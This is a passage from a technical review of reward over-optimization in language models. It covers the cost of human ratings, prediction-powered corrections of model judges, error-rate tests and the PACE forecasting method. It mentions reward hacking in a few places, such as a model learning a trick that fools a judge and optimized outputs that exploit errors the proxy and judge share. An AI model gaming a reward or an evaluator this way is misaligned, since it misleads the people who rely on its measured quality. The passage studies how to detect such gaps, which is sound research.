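Asking raters to explain their judgments also raises the cost per pair. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) allowed 15 minutes for judging eight pairs of programs in its qualification test. At that speed, the €14 hourly rate for its main task comes to about €0.44 per pair. When raters also had to write a rationale, they completed an estimated six pairs an hour at about €15 an hour, or about €2.50 per pair.

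Expert rates depend heavily on the country and profession. *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of legal consultations, paid two experts with master's degrees in law $15 an hour. Each checked 800 short consultations for missing information in 15 hours, or $0.28 per consultation. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing attorneys judged complex legal documents. The researchers valued the attorneys' time at $1,000 an hour for those from partner firms and $125 for others, although much of it was donated.

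The attorneys made 1,530 pairwise choices and 1,539 rubric assessments, together worth about $48,500. Each choice took less than half as long as an assessment, so if the same mix of lawyers did both, a choice cost at most about $10.50. Choices were also more informative, matching the intended order of quality 66.9 percent of the time, compared with 54.2 percent for rubric assessments. That order came from instructing a language model to write documents of different quality. By the rule, detecting a quality difference of this kind would take about 90 choices or 1,500 rubric-based comparisons, though the second number is very uncertain because 54.2 percent is so close to 50.

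Pairwise choices don't always save time. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that they were not significantly faster than direct ratings among eight participants. A rating took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading the caption.

GDPval's judgments are among the most expensive. Comparisons took over an hour on average, and an expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes. That review cost an estimated $86 at median wages, which Patwardhan and colleagues say is probably too low for experts who averaged 14 years' experience. Two experts still agreed only 71 percent of the time, so a study that pays more per judgment still needs many judgments.

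These are the approximate costs of detecting a 5-point fall in different kinds of work:

| Kind of judgment | Cost each | Direct comparison (1,050) | Through a reference (4,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short replies, crowdworkers (Dubois and colleagues) | $0.30 | $315 | $1,260 |
| Long videos, crowdworkers (*PlaylistEval*) | $1.23 | $1,300 | $5,200 |
| Programs, with reasons (*Subjective Code Preferences*) | €2.50 | €2,600 | €10,500 |
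| Legal documents, attorneys (Yang, Chen and colleagues) | $10.50 | $11,000 | $44,100 |
| Professional work, first reviews (Patwardhan and colleagues) | $86 | $90,300 | $361,200 |

### A full budget

The table leaves out training, checks and rejected work. *AlpacaFarm* paid each candidate $6.50 for a qualification round, including $0.50 for reading the guidelines. It kept 16 of the 34 candidates and later removed one whose choices agreed with GPT-4's only about half the time. *PlaylistEval* used trivial questions for 10 percent of its samples and discarded all ratings from any worker who failed one.

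Suppose researchers want to find the peak among six levels of optimization and then test for a 5-point fall with new labels. They use crowdworkers at *AlpacaFarm*'s 2023 prices, lose the work of one rater in 16, and repeat a tenth of the usable comparisons to estimate the flip rate:

| Item | Judgments | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First round, six levels with 200 judgments each | 1,200 | $360 |
| Second round, direct comparison with the apparent peak | 1,050 | $315 |
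| Replacements for the removed rater's work | 150 | $45 |
| Repeated comparisons | 225 | $68 |
| Attention checks, 10 percent of everything shown | 292 | $88 |
| Qualification of 34 candidates, with the 20 percent fee | | $265 |
| Total | 2,917 | about $1,140 |

The complete plan costs more than three times as much as the 1,050 judgments in the power calculation. This estimate assumes a new prompt for every comparison except the repeats, and it excludes the researchers' time for writing instructions and answering raters' questions. A second training run to test whether the decline recurs would need its own labels.

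For short replies, the total is still small next to the other costs of developing a model. At GDPval's price for a first review, the same number of judgments would cost about $250,000, not counting the experts' video interviews, background checks, training and quizzes. That price gives researchers a strong reason to use a model judge for some of the work, or to test only the two levels of optimization that a decision depends on.

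## Can a model judge stretch a small set of human labels?

A model judge can score thousands of outputs at little cost, but a study that uses only those scores as its gold standard inherits the judge's bias. Researchers can avoid this by having people label a small random sample of the same outputs and using those labels to correct the judge's average score.

### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 outputs an average score of 72 out of 100. People rate a random sample of 400 of these outputs. On that sample, the people's average is 61 and the judge's is 70.

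1. The judge's average over all outputs is 72.
2. The average human-minus-judge difference on the labeled outputs is 61 − 70 = −9.
3. The sum, 63, estimates what people's average would be if they rated all 10,000.

Every output had the same chance of entering the sample, so the sample's average difference between human and judge ratings is an unbiased estimate of the difference over the whole set. Adding it to the judge's average over the whole set gives an unbiased estimate of the average human rating, even if the judge is poor. If the judge gave every output 100, the correction would be −39 and the estimate would be 61, the same as from the human ratings alone.

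The judge is useful because it shows whether the sample was lucky. Its scores were 2 points lower on the 400 outputs than on the whole set, so the sample probably contained slightly worse outputs than usual, and the estimate rises from 61 to 63. That adjustment should be smaller if the judge's scores follow people's only loosely, so researchers multiply it by a weight w:

estimate = people's average on the sample + w × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the sample).

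The bracket averages zero over repeated samples, so any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. The most precise weight is the human-judge correlation r times the standard deviation of the human ratings, divided by that of the judge's scores. With n human labels and N judge scores, the variance is then

(human variance / n) × [1 − r²(1 − n/N)].

With unlimited judge scores, the factor in square brackets falls to 1 − r², so each human label is worth 1/(1 − r²) labels. The last column applies this to the 1,052 judgments needed to detect a 55 percent preference:

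| Correlation r | Value of each label | Human judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1,052 |
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 957 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 789 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 537 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 200 |

The weight matters when the judge is weak. If human and judge scores are equally spread out and their correlation r is 0.3, giving the judge full weight (w = 1) makes the variance 40 percent larger than it would be with the human labels alone.

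A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee a useful correlation. Suppose people accept 90 percent of outputs, and a judge also accepts 90 percent but picks them at random. The two agree 82 percent of the time and the judge has no average bias, but r is zero, so using the judge doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

### Planning a study with known sampling probabilities

Angelopoulos and colleagues named this approach prediction-powered inference in 2023. In 2018, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang had already proposed an essentially equivalent method for evaluating generated text, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024). The 2018 method made human labels only about 10 percent more efficient with the automatic metrics of that time.

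The approach is also a case of doubly robust estimation, which statisticians developed for missing data. Here the missing data are the human ratings of unlabeled outputs. Researchers can fill in these ratings with predictions, or they can give more weight to the observed ratings that were less likely to be collected. A doubly robust estimate combines both methods and is valid if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, notes that researchers who choose which outputs people label know the probabilities exactly, so the estimate is valid even if the predictions are poor. This guarantee fails if raters skip outputs they find difficult, because the actual probabilities then differ from the planned ones.

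Kim uses the variance formula to plan studies. If a study would need n* human ratings without a judge, and the judge scores N outputs, it needs

n = n*(1 − r²) / (1 − r²n*/N)

ratings with one. For n* = 200 this gives:

| r² (r) | 400 judge scores | 2,000 judge scores | Unlimited judge scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (0.84) | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.49 (0.70) | 136 | 108 | 102 |
| 0.25 (0.50) | 172 | 154 | 150 |

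Kim's main example has an r² of 0.70. A researcher who mistook this for a correlation of 0.70 would plan for 65 human ratings when the study needs 108. A small pilot can also lead to too few ratings by overestimating the correlation, so Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low estimate of it.

Kim also calculates the benefit of labeling more outputs where the judge is less reliable. With 500 outputs on which r² is 0.8 and 500 on which it is 0.3, the best plan uses 94 labels, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. Labeling the same share of each group takes about 101, so the reduction is small. The largest reduction in Kim's comparisons is 12.9 percent, for groups with r² of 0.8 and 0.1. All these calculations use assumed correlations, so how many fewer labels a real study needs depends on how well its judge predicts its raters.

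### The twofold limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that, for pass-or-fail scores, r² can't exceed one half if the judge's rate of agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's pass rate. Adding the judge then helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would, however many outputs it scores. They also prove that, with random sampling and no further information about the outputs, no other unbiased method beats the best-weighted estimate.

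Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly, and the judge grades 90 percent of those answers correctly. Even if the judge catches every wrong answer, it must also reject an equal number of correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. This gives an r² of 0.44, which makes each human label as informative as 1.8 labels used without the judge.

In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the best possible gain from pass-or-fail judge scores exceeded a factor of two only when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and experts supplying the true labels, the gain approached two for some models but never reached it. Today's judges are stronger, but so are the models they evaluate, and the limit depends on how the two compare. Dorner and colleagues show that it rises to four if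 the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, which is plausible for tasks much easier to check than to do.

The condition often fails in studies of over-optimization. If optimized outputs win 55 percent of comparisons with a reference, a judge that agrees with people 75 percent of the time exceeds that success rate, so the theorem sets no limit. The saving is still modest. When people and judge each choose the optimized output about half the time, the correlation is roughly

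r = 2 × agreement − 1,

so 75 percent agreement makes each human label worth 1.33, and doubling its value requires about 85 percent.

Rater error makes 85 percent agreement with single votes hard to reach. The summarization researchers' agreement implies a flip rate of 0.16, so a judge that always picked the output that raters would settle on would match only 84 percent of single votes. Its correlation with those votes would be 0.68, making each vote worth 1.86 votes without a judge. No judge could do better, because raters' random mistakes can't be predicted.

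### Smaller savings when comparing systems

The proxy-gold gap depends on a change in quality, so the relevant correlation is between the difference in human scores and the difference in judge scores for two systems on the same prompts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured this correlation on six sets of machine translations. Each set had human scores for 11 to 17 translation systems on at least 1,000 texts, and scores from at least 25 automatic metrics.

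The share of human labels a metric saves is the squared correlation of these differences, averaged over pairs of systems. The best metric saved 15.5 percent of labels on the English-German set and 13.5 percent on the English-Russian set. BLEU, an older metric that counts matching phrases, saved less than 2 percent on either. Averaged across all metrics, the correlation with individual human scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.43 over the six sets, but the correlation with human score differences was only 0.17 to 0.25. A metric's scores can track how hard a text is to translate without tracking which system translated it better.

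Having people score both systems on the same texts still helped. Using separate texts for each system increased the variance of the combined estimate by 11 to 167 percent, depending on the set.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi then treated each set's full human scores as the truth and repeatedly hid most of them. GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, gave narrow 95 percent intervals when used alone, but they contained the true difference only about 30 percent of the time. Combining GEMBA with human labels gave intervals that contained the true difference close to 95 percent of the time and were narrower than those from human labels alone.

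Very small samples are a problem even for the combined method. In simulations with 20 human labels and no true difference, its standard significance test reported a difference in up to 12.3 percent of trials instead of the expected 5 percent, partly because it had to estimate the weight and variances from so few labels. A permutation test stayed close to 5 percent. It repeatedly reverses the signs of randomly chosen human differences and their matching metric differences, then checks how unusual the original result is compared with the recalculated ones.

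The value of the 15.5 percent saving depends on how much each judgment costs. A 1,050-judgment comparison would need about 160 fewer judgments, which would save roughly $50 at AlpacaFarm's price per label and $14,000 at GDPval's price for a first review.

### Estimating the judge's error rates

Another method uses a small set of human-labeled outputs to estimate the judge's error rates, then has the judge label a much larger set. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen threshold. The human labels are used to estimate how often the judge flags real failures (the true positive rate) and how often it flags acceptable outputs (the false positive rate).

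Suppose the threshold is 25 percent, and the judge flags 90 percent of failures and 10 percent of acceptable outputs. A model exactly at the threshold would have

0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 10 = 30 percent

of its outputs flagged. The model passes if the judge flags sufficiently fewer than 30 percent. The required margin allows for uncertainty in the two error rates as well as in the flagged share. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, it is about 5 points, so the model passes if the judge flags less than 25 percent.

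The paper gives the exact condition under which this test beats using the human labels alone. For a failure rate near 25 percent and unlimited judge labels, its formulas imply the following values for each human label, shown beside those from the best-weighted correction:

| Judge flags | Error-rate test | Prediction-powered estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of failures, 10% of acceptable outputs | 1.33 | 2.33 |
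| 80% of failures, 20% of acceptable outputs | 0.42 | 1.42 |

With the weaker judge, the error-rate test would do worse than using the human labels alone. The test uses those labels only to estimate the judge's errors and ignores the failure rate in the human sample, which is direct evidence about the model. Feng and colleagues also found that prediction-powered methods were usually more powerful than the error-rate test, both in simulations and on datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety. They accept the lower power because the error rates help researchers diagnose and choose judges. They warn that choosing a judge on the same human labels used in the test makes false certification more likely.

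If researchers knew the error rates exactly, the test would outperform the prediction-powered methods Feng and colleagues tried. But rates measured at one level of optimization may not hold at another, because they can change with the outputs. In experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, raters approved more wrong answers after optimization, and a model judge could become less reliable in the same way. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds both error rates into its estimate, and offers a version with separate groups of outputs for judges whose performance is uneven.

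### A new correction at every optimization strength

A correction to the judge's scores is valid only for the outputs from which researchers drew the human-labeled sample. Suppose people would give outputs an average of 60 before optimization and 56 after. The judge overrates them by 2 points before and 9 after, so its averages are 62 and 65. If people label only outputs from before optimization, the researchers will subtract 2 from both averages and report a rise from 60 to 63. Quality fell by 4 points, so the reported change is wrong by 7.

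Checking that agreement stays constant wouldn't reveal this problem. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85 percent agreement can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 15 points, depending on which mistakes it makes. They conclude that researchers must estimate the bias separately for each model. Their experiments compared separate models, but the same reasoning applies to the versions saved during training and to each value of n in best-of-n.

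Researchers therefore can't reuse the correction from one optimization strength at another, so people must label a random subset at every strength for which the study reports a gold reward. Researchers can still reuse the weight w from another strength, since a poor weight makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Such a study still needs many human labels. With 200 per strength and r = 0.5, using the judge lowers the standard error of a win rate near 50 percent only from 3.5 to 3.1 points. Researchers could label fewer outputs at each strength by assuming that the judge's bias grows linearly with strength. But if the model suddenly learned a trick that fooled the judge, a straight line would miss much of the jump in bias.

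### When the judge resembles the proxy

If the judge and the proxy share an error, optimization will raise both scores. The correction still removes the judge's error because it uses human labels of the optimized outputs, but the judge saves fewer of those labels.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the proxy equals gold reward plus independent noise, with variances of 1 and 0.5. Suppose also that human labels have no error and the proxy serves as the judge. On ordinary outputs r² is two thirds, so each human label is worth three without a judge. Best-of-16 selects outputs with high proxy scores, and these scores vary less, so r² falls to about 0.37 and each label is worth 1.6. On these selected outputs, a different judge with equally large errors unrelated to the proxy's would make each label worth about 2.1. A correlation measured before optimization would overstate the saving from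 either judge.

The correction can't remove errors that raters share with the proxy, because it estimates the average rating that these raters would give all the outputs.

### Labeling only the disagreements

Having people check only the outputs on which the judge and the proxy disagree saves money on labels, but it misses many outputs that exploit an error the two share, because the judge and the proxy will agree on those.

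Suppose the judge and proxy agree on 8,000 of 10,000 comparisons between optimized outputs and a reference. The judge overstates the optimized outputs' win rate by 6 points when the two agree and by 20 points when they disagree, an average of 8.8 points. If people label only the disagreements, researchers can estimate only the 20-point error. Subtracting 20 points from the overall win rate would overcorrect by 11.2 points, and correcting only the disagreements would leave 4.8 points of bias.

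Researchers can still label disagreements more often if every comparison has a known, nonzero chance of selection. They might draw 200 comparisons at random from each group, which gives selection probabilities of 2.5 percent for agreements and 10 percent for disagreements. Dividing each human-minus-judge difference by the comparison's selection probability makes a labeled agreement count for 40 comparisons and a labeled disagreement for 10. On average, this gives the correct adjustment of 8.8 points.

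Very low labeling probabilities make the estimate unstable. If people labeled only 20 of the 8,000 agreements, each label would count for 400 comparisons, and one unusual judgment could move the estimated win rate by 4 points. Kim's calculations suggest that uneven labeling saves little even under favorable conditions, so a simple random sample is often better.

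## Can a small set of repeated ratings predict the gap in advance?

The methods described so far require people to label the optimized outputs. PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion), a method by Choi and colleagues, is meant to forecast the effect of optimization beforehand. In their example, a developer has human ratings for 300 outputs and is deciding whether to generate 1,000 more and optimize them against a reward model. PACE uses the 300 rated outputs to estimate how much a given amount of optimization would improve human-rated quality.

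The proxy-gold gap also depends on the gain in proxy score, but developers can calculate that without human labels. If the proxy's scores and the human ratings are on a common scale, developers can therefore use a forecast of the human gain to forecast the gap.

### Reweighting outputs by their proxy scores

PACE models optimization as reweighting existing outputs. All outputs start with equal weight. The new weight of an output with proxy score r is proportional to e^(tr), where t sets the strength of optimization. As t grows, weight moves to the outputs with the highest scores. The KL divergence d between the new and original weights measures how far the weights have moved.

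Suppose there are only three summaries, and t is 0.5:

| Proxy score | Human rating | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33.3% | 18.6% |
| 2 | 4 | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| 3 | 4 | 33.3% | 50.6% |

The distance d is 0.078. The average human rating rises by 0.29, from 3.33 to 3.63, and the average proxy score rises by 0.32. If both use the same scale, the gap is 0.03.

No other set of weights at the same distance gives a higher average proxy score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) therefore uses this reweighting as an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Real training may raise the proxy score less at the same distance.

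### The forecast

For small distances, Choi and colleagues show that the gain in human rating is approximately

A√d + Bd.

The square root appears because, when t is small, the gain grows in proportion to t and the distance in proportion to t².

To define A and B, let J be an output's human rating minus the average rating. Let Z be its proxy score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With all averages taken over the outputs before optimization,

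A = √2 × average(JZ)

B = average(JZ²) − ⅔ × average(JZ) × average(Z³).

A measures alignment and is the product of √2, the correlation between proxy and human scores, and the standard deviation of the human ratings. B measures curvature. If A is positive and B is negative, the gain grows more slowly than it would if B were zero.

The first term of B compares outputs at both extremes of the proxy's range with the rest. The second term corrects for skewness. If a few proxy scores are far above the others, reweighting increases KL distance faster, so a given d gives less improvement. The correction can be as large as the first term. For Skywork, a public reward model, and human ratings of the coherence of summaries, the first term was −0.082 and the correction was +0.090, so B was close to zero.

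With A = 0.4, B = −0.3 and d = 0.10, the forecast is

0.4 × 0.316 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.126 − 0.030 = 0.096

rating points. For the three summaries above, A is 1.15 and B is −0.33. The formula gives a gain of 0.297, close to the exact 0.294, while A alone gives 0.323.

### What ratings does the method need?

PACE requires at least two people to rate each output on a numerical scale. In most of their tests, Choi and colleagues used one rater's scores as the proxy and the average of the other raters' scores as the target. If the target included the proxy rater's scores, that person's random errors would count as agreement between proxy and target. When the proxy is a reward model or a model judge, the target can be the average of all the raters' scores.

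The researchers randomly chose 30 percent of the outputs to estimate A and B, then compared the forecast with the exact effect of reweighting the other 70 percent. They repeated this 50 times for each combination of proxy and target. On SummEval, which has 1,600 rated summaries, the 30 percent sample is 480. Using 160 summaries instead increased the average error at d = 0.10 from 0.017 to 0.026, while using 800 reduced it only to 0.016.

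Adding a second expert rating reduced the average error in B from 0.062 to 0.043 and the error of the forecast curve from 0.027 to 0.014. Part of this improvement comes from the test's design, because the target was the average of the same two experts' ratings. With one expert, the estimate includes that person's tastes as well as random error. Going from one crowdworker to four reduced the error in B only from 0.066 to 0.059.

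The researchers also added random noise to the ratings. Including B no longer improved the forecast once the noise had a standard deviation equal to that of the experts' ratings, or half that of the crowdworkers'. Errors in B don't seem to fully explain this. With the strongest noise, the error in the forecast from crowdworkers' ratings rose from 0.010 to 0.022, but the error in B stayed at 0.059. The researchers kept the noisy ratings within the original scale, so noise could only lower the highest possible ratings and raise the lowest. This probably made good and bad summaries look more alike and reduced A.

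### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main tests cover human ratings of summaries (SummEval), translations (WMT) and stories (OpenMEVA), plus a second test on SummEval with GPT-4o as the proxy. These are the average errors at d = 0.10:

| Test | A and B | A alone | Reliability only | No gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, human proxy | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.215 |
| WMT, human proxy | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.623 | 0.852 |
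| OpenMEVA, human proxy | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.333 |
| SummEval, GPT-4o proxy | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.151 | 0.068 |

The last column is also the average actual gain, so PACE's typical error was 8 percent of the gain on SummEval with human proxies and 17 percent with GPT-4o. Errors can't be compared between rows that use different rating scales.

The reliability forecast assumes that the proxy's errors are unrelated to quality, and uses only the spread of the proxy's scores and of the human ratings. It can fail completely. When the researchers shuffled the proxy scores among the SummEval summaries, the actual gain was zero, but the forecast was still about 0.30.

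Most of PACE's accuracy comes from A. The B term typically made up 3 to 13 percent of the forecast at d = 0.10, depending on the test, and adding it reduced the error in 56 to 67 percent of the random splits. On OpenMEVA, the benefit of adding B across the whole curve could have been due to chance. A correlation and the spread of human ratings therefore give most of the forecast at these distances.

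The researchers also tried three reward models as proxies on SummEval. Including B reduced the average forecast error from between 0.014 and 0.016 rating points to about 0.011, while actual gains ranged from 0.03 to 0.08. Relative to the gain, forecasts for reward models were less accurate than those for human proxies.

All of these tests reweighted outputs that people had already rated. The researchers split the outputs at random, so the forecast and test outputs closely resembled each other and often came from the same prompts and systems. Estimates of A and B did not always transfer between datasets. On standardized ratings, applying SummEval's estimates to OpenMEVA gave an error of 0.130, compared with 0.017 when the researchers estimated A and B from OpenMEVA itself.

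### Calibration curves do about as well

A more direct method is to estimate the average human rating at each proxy score, then average those estimates using the new weights. To get the estimates, researchers can divide proxy scores into bins, fit a smooth curve called a spline, or use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases.

Isotonic regression did about as well as PACE when both used only the rated outputs. It usually did better when it could also use the proxy scores of the outputs to be optimized. These errors are averages over five distances from 0.01 to 0.10:

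| Test | PACE | Isotonic, rated outputs only | Isotonic, with the new proxy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, human proxy | 0.0119 | 0.0117 | 0.0091 |
| WMT, human proxy | 0.0592 | 0.0588 | 0.0521 |
| OpenMEVA, human proxy | 0.0099 | 0.0098 | 0.0071 |
| SummEval, GPT-4o proxy | 0.0081 | 0.0083 | 0.0081 |

Proxy scores take little compute, so a developer who has already generated the new outputs has little reason to prefer PACE. Reweighting the rated outputs and calculating their gain requires no new outputs and was as accurate as the formula. PACE's advantage is that it summarizes the curve in two numbers and separates alignment from curvature. All of these forecasts require the repeated ratings.

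### From reweighting to real optimization

The main tests stop at a distance of d = 0.10, which is very mild optimization. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, reweighting to this distance raises their average by 0.45 standard deviations. Best-of-2 has a distance of about 0.19, and Stiennon and colleagues' summarization models reached 3.8 with the strongest of the three penalties discussed earlier.

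Choi and colleagues calculated the effect of best-of-n at 2,101 combinations of dataset, proxy and n. Only four were within the tested range, all with n = 2 and proxies that gave 85 to 89 percent of the summaries the same top score. They also extended the reweighting test on SummEval to d = 0.20, where the average error was 0.022 for human proxies and 0.017 for GPT-4o. This test doesn't validate the forecast for best-of-2, because best-of-n selects by rank and the forecast assumes weights based on the scores themselves.

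The main tests also reweighted outputs from all prompts together, which can move weight from difficult prompts to easy ones. A deployed system has to answer the prompts it receives, so it can't gain quality that way. A forecast for such a system should calculate A and B separately for each prompt and then average each across prompts.

The researchers did this in their one training experiment. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with direct preference optimization on 968 pairs of answers, chosen by the Skywork reward model. A second reward model supplied the target scores, so no people judged the results. The researchers took 32 existing answers to each of 200 prompts and gave more weight to those that training had made more likely, rather than generating new answers from the trained models and scoring them.

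At an average distance of 0.04, the gain was 0.021, about half the 0.042 that ideal reweighting would have given. PACE's average error was 0.017, which implies a forecast of about 0.038, nearly twice the gain from training. Predicting no gain would have given an error of 0.021, only slightly worse. Including B helped a little, but the researchers acknowledge that this was partly because two errors cancelled. The negative B lowered the forecast, and training also produced a smaller gain than ideal reweighting would have.

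Single labels and pairwise choices, which make up most reward-model training data, remain untested. Pairwise choices would need a model such as Bradley-Terry to convert them into scores, which would add assumptions. Single ratings are a more promising extension when the proxy is a model. A and B are averages of human ratings multiplied by quantities that depend only on the proxy, so random rating errors unrelated to the proxy should average out. Rating 600 outputs once might therefore work better than rating 300 twice, though rating twice also shows how much raters disagree.

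### What this leaves for predicting a turnover

The forecast has the same form as the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, so A and B determine where it would peak. With A = 0.4 and B = −0.3, the peak is at d = 0.44, close to the distance of best-of-3. But PACE uses only ratings from before optimization, whereas Gao and colleagues fitted their curve to gold scores from optimized outputs. The forecast peak is an extrapolation to more than four times the tested distance, and Choi and colleagues say they have not validated it.

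Small errors in B also move the peak a long way. The typical standard error of B on SummEval was 0.057. With A fixed at 0.4, a 95 percent interval around B = −0.3 would put the peak between d = 0.24 and d = 1.1, or from just above best-of-2 to about best-of-7. The actual uncertainty is larger because A and the formula also have errors. In 25 to 53 percent of the random splits, depending on the test, the interval for B included zero, so the data could not establish that the forecast had a peak.

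A negative B also does not mean that quality will eventually fall. In the example with three summaries, B is negative because the lowest-scoring summary is poor, but the highest-scoring one is rated at least as high as the others, so moving more weight to it can never reduce the average rating.

One of the researchers' own experiments gives another reason to distrust the calculated peak. In all four groups of SummEval ratings, using the average of two raters as the proxy, instead of one rater, increased A but also made B more negative and lowered the calculated peak. A more reliable proxy should not usually reduce the greatest improvement that selection can achieve.

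Isotonic regression can't predict a turnover either. Its estimated human rating never falls as the proxy score rises, so moving weight to higher scores can never lower the predicted average. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examines when the true curve falls, for proxies that equal the true reward plus an independent error. With normally distributed errors, the curve always rises. It can fall at high scores if very large errors are common enough that an extreme proxy score is more likely to come from a poor output with a huge error than from a good one with a smaller error. A few hundred ratings from an ordinary sample may include almost none of these poor outputs.

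In the GPT-4o test on SummEval, the forecast of a gain was correct for mild optimization but did not rule out a later decline. At d = 0.10, average human ratings rose for all four qualities that people judged. But for two of the four, the summaries that GPT-4o scored highest had human ratings below the overall average, so strong enough reweighting toward those summaries would turn the gain into a loss.

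*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward either moves in only one direction as optimization increases or has exactly one turning point. If those conditions hold, researchers who see a decline after a gain don't need to search for a second peak, but the theorem doesn't give the location of the first.

A developer can still use PACE to check whether mild optimization is likely to help. A clearly negative A suggests that even mild optimization will reduce quality. Finding a turnover requires human labels on strongly optimized outputs, because no number of repeated ratings of the original sample can measure the quality of outputs unlike any in it.
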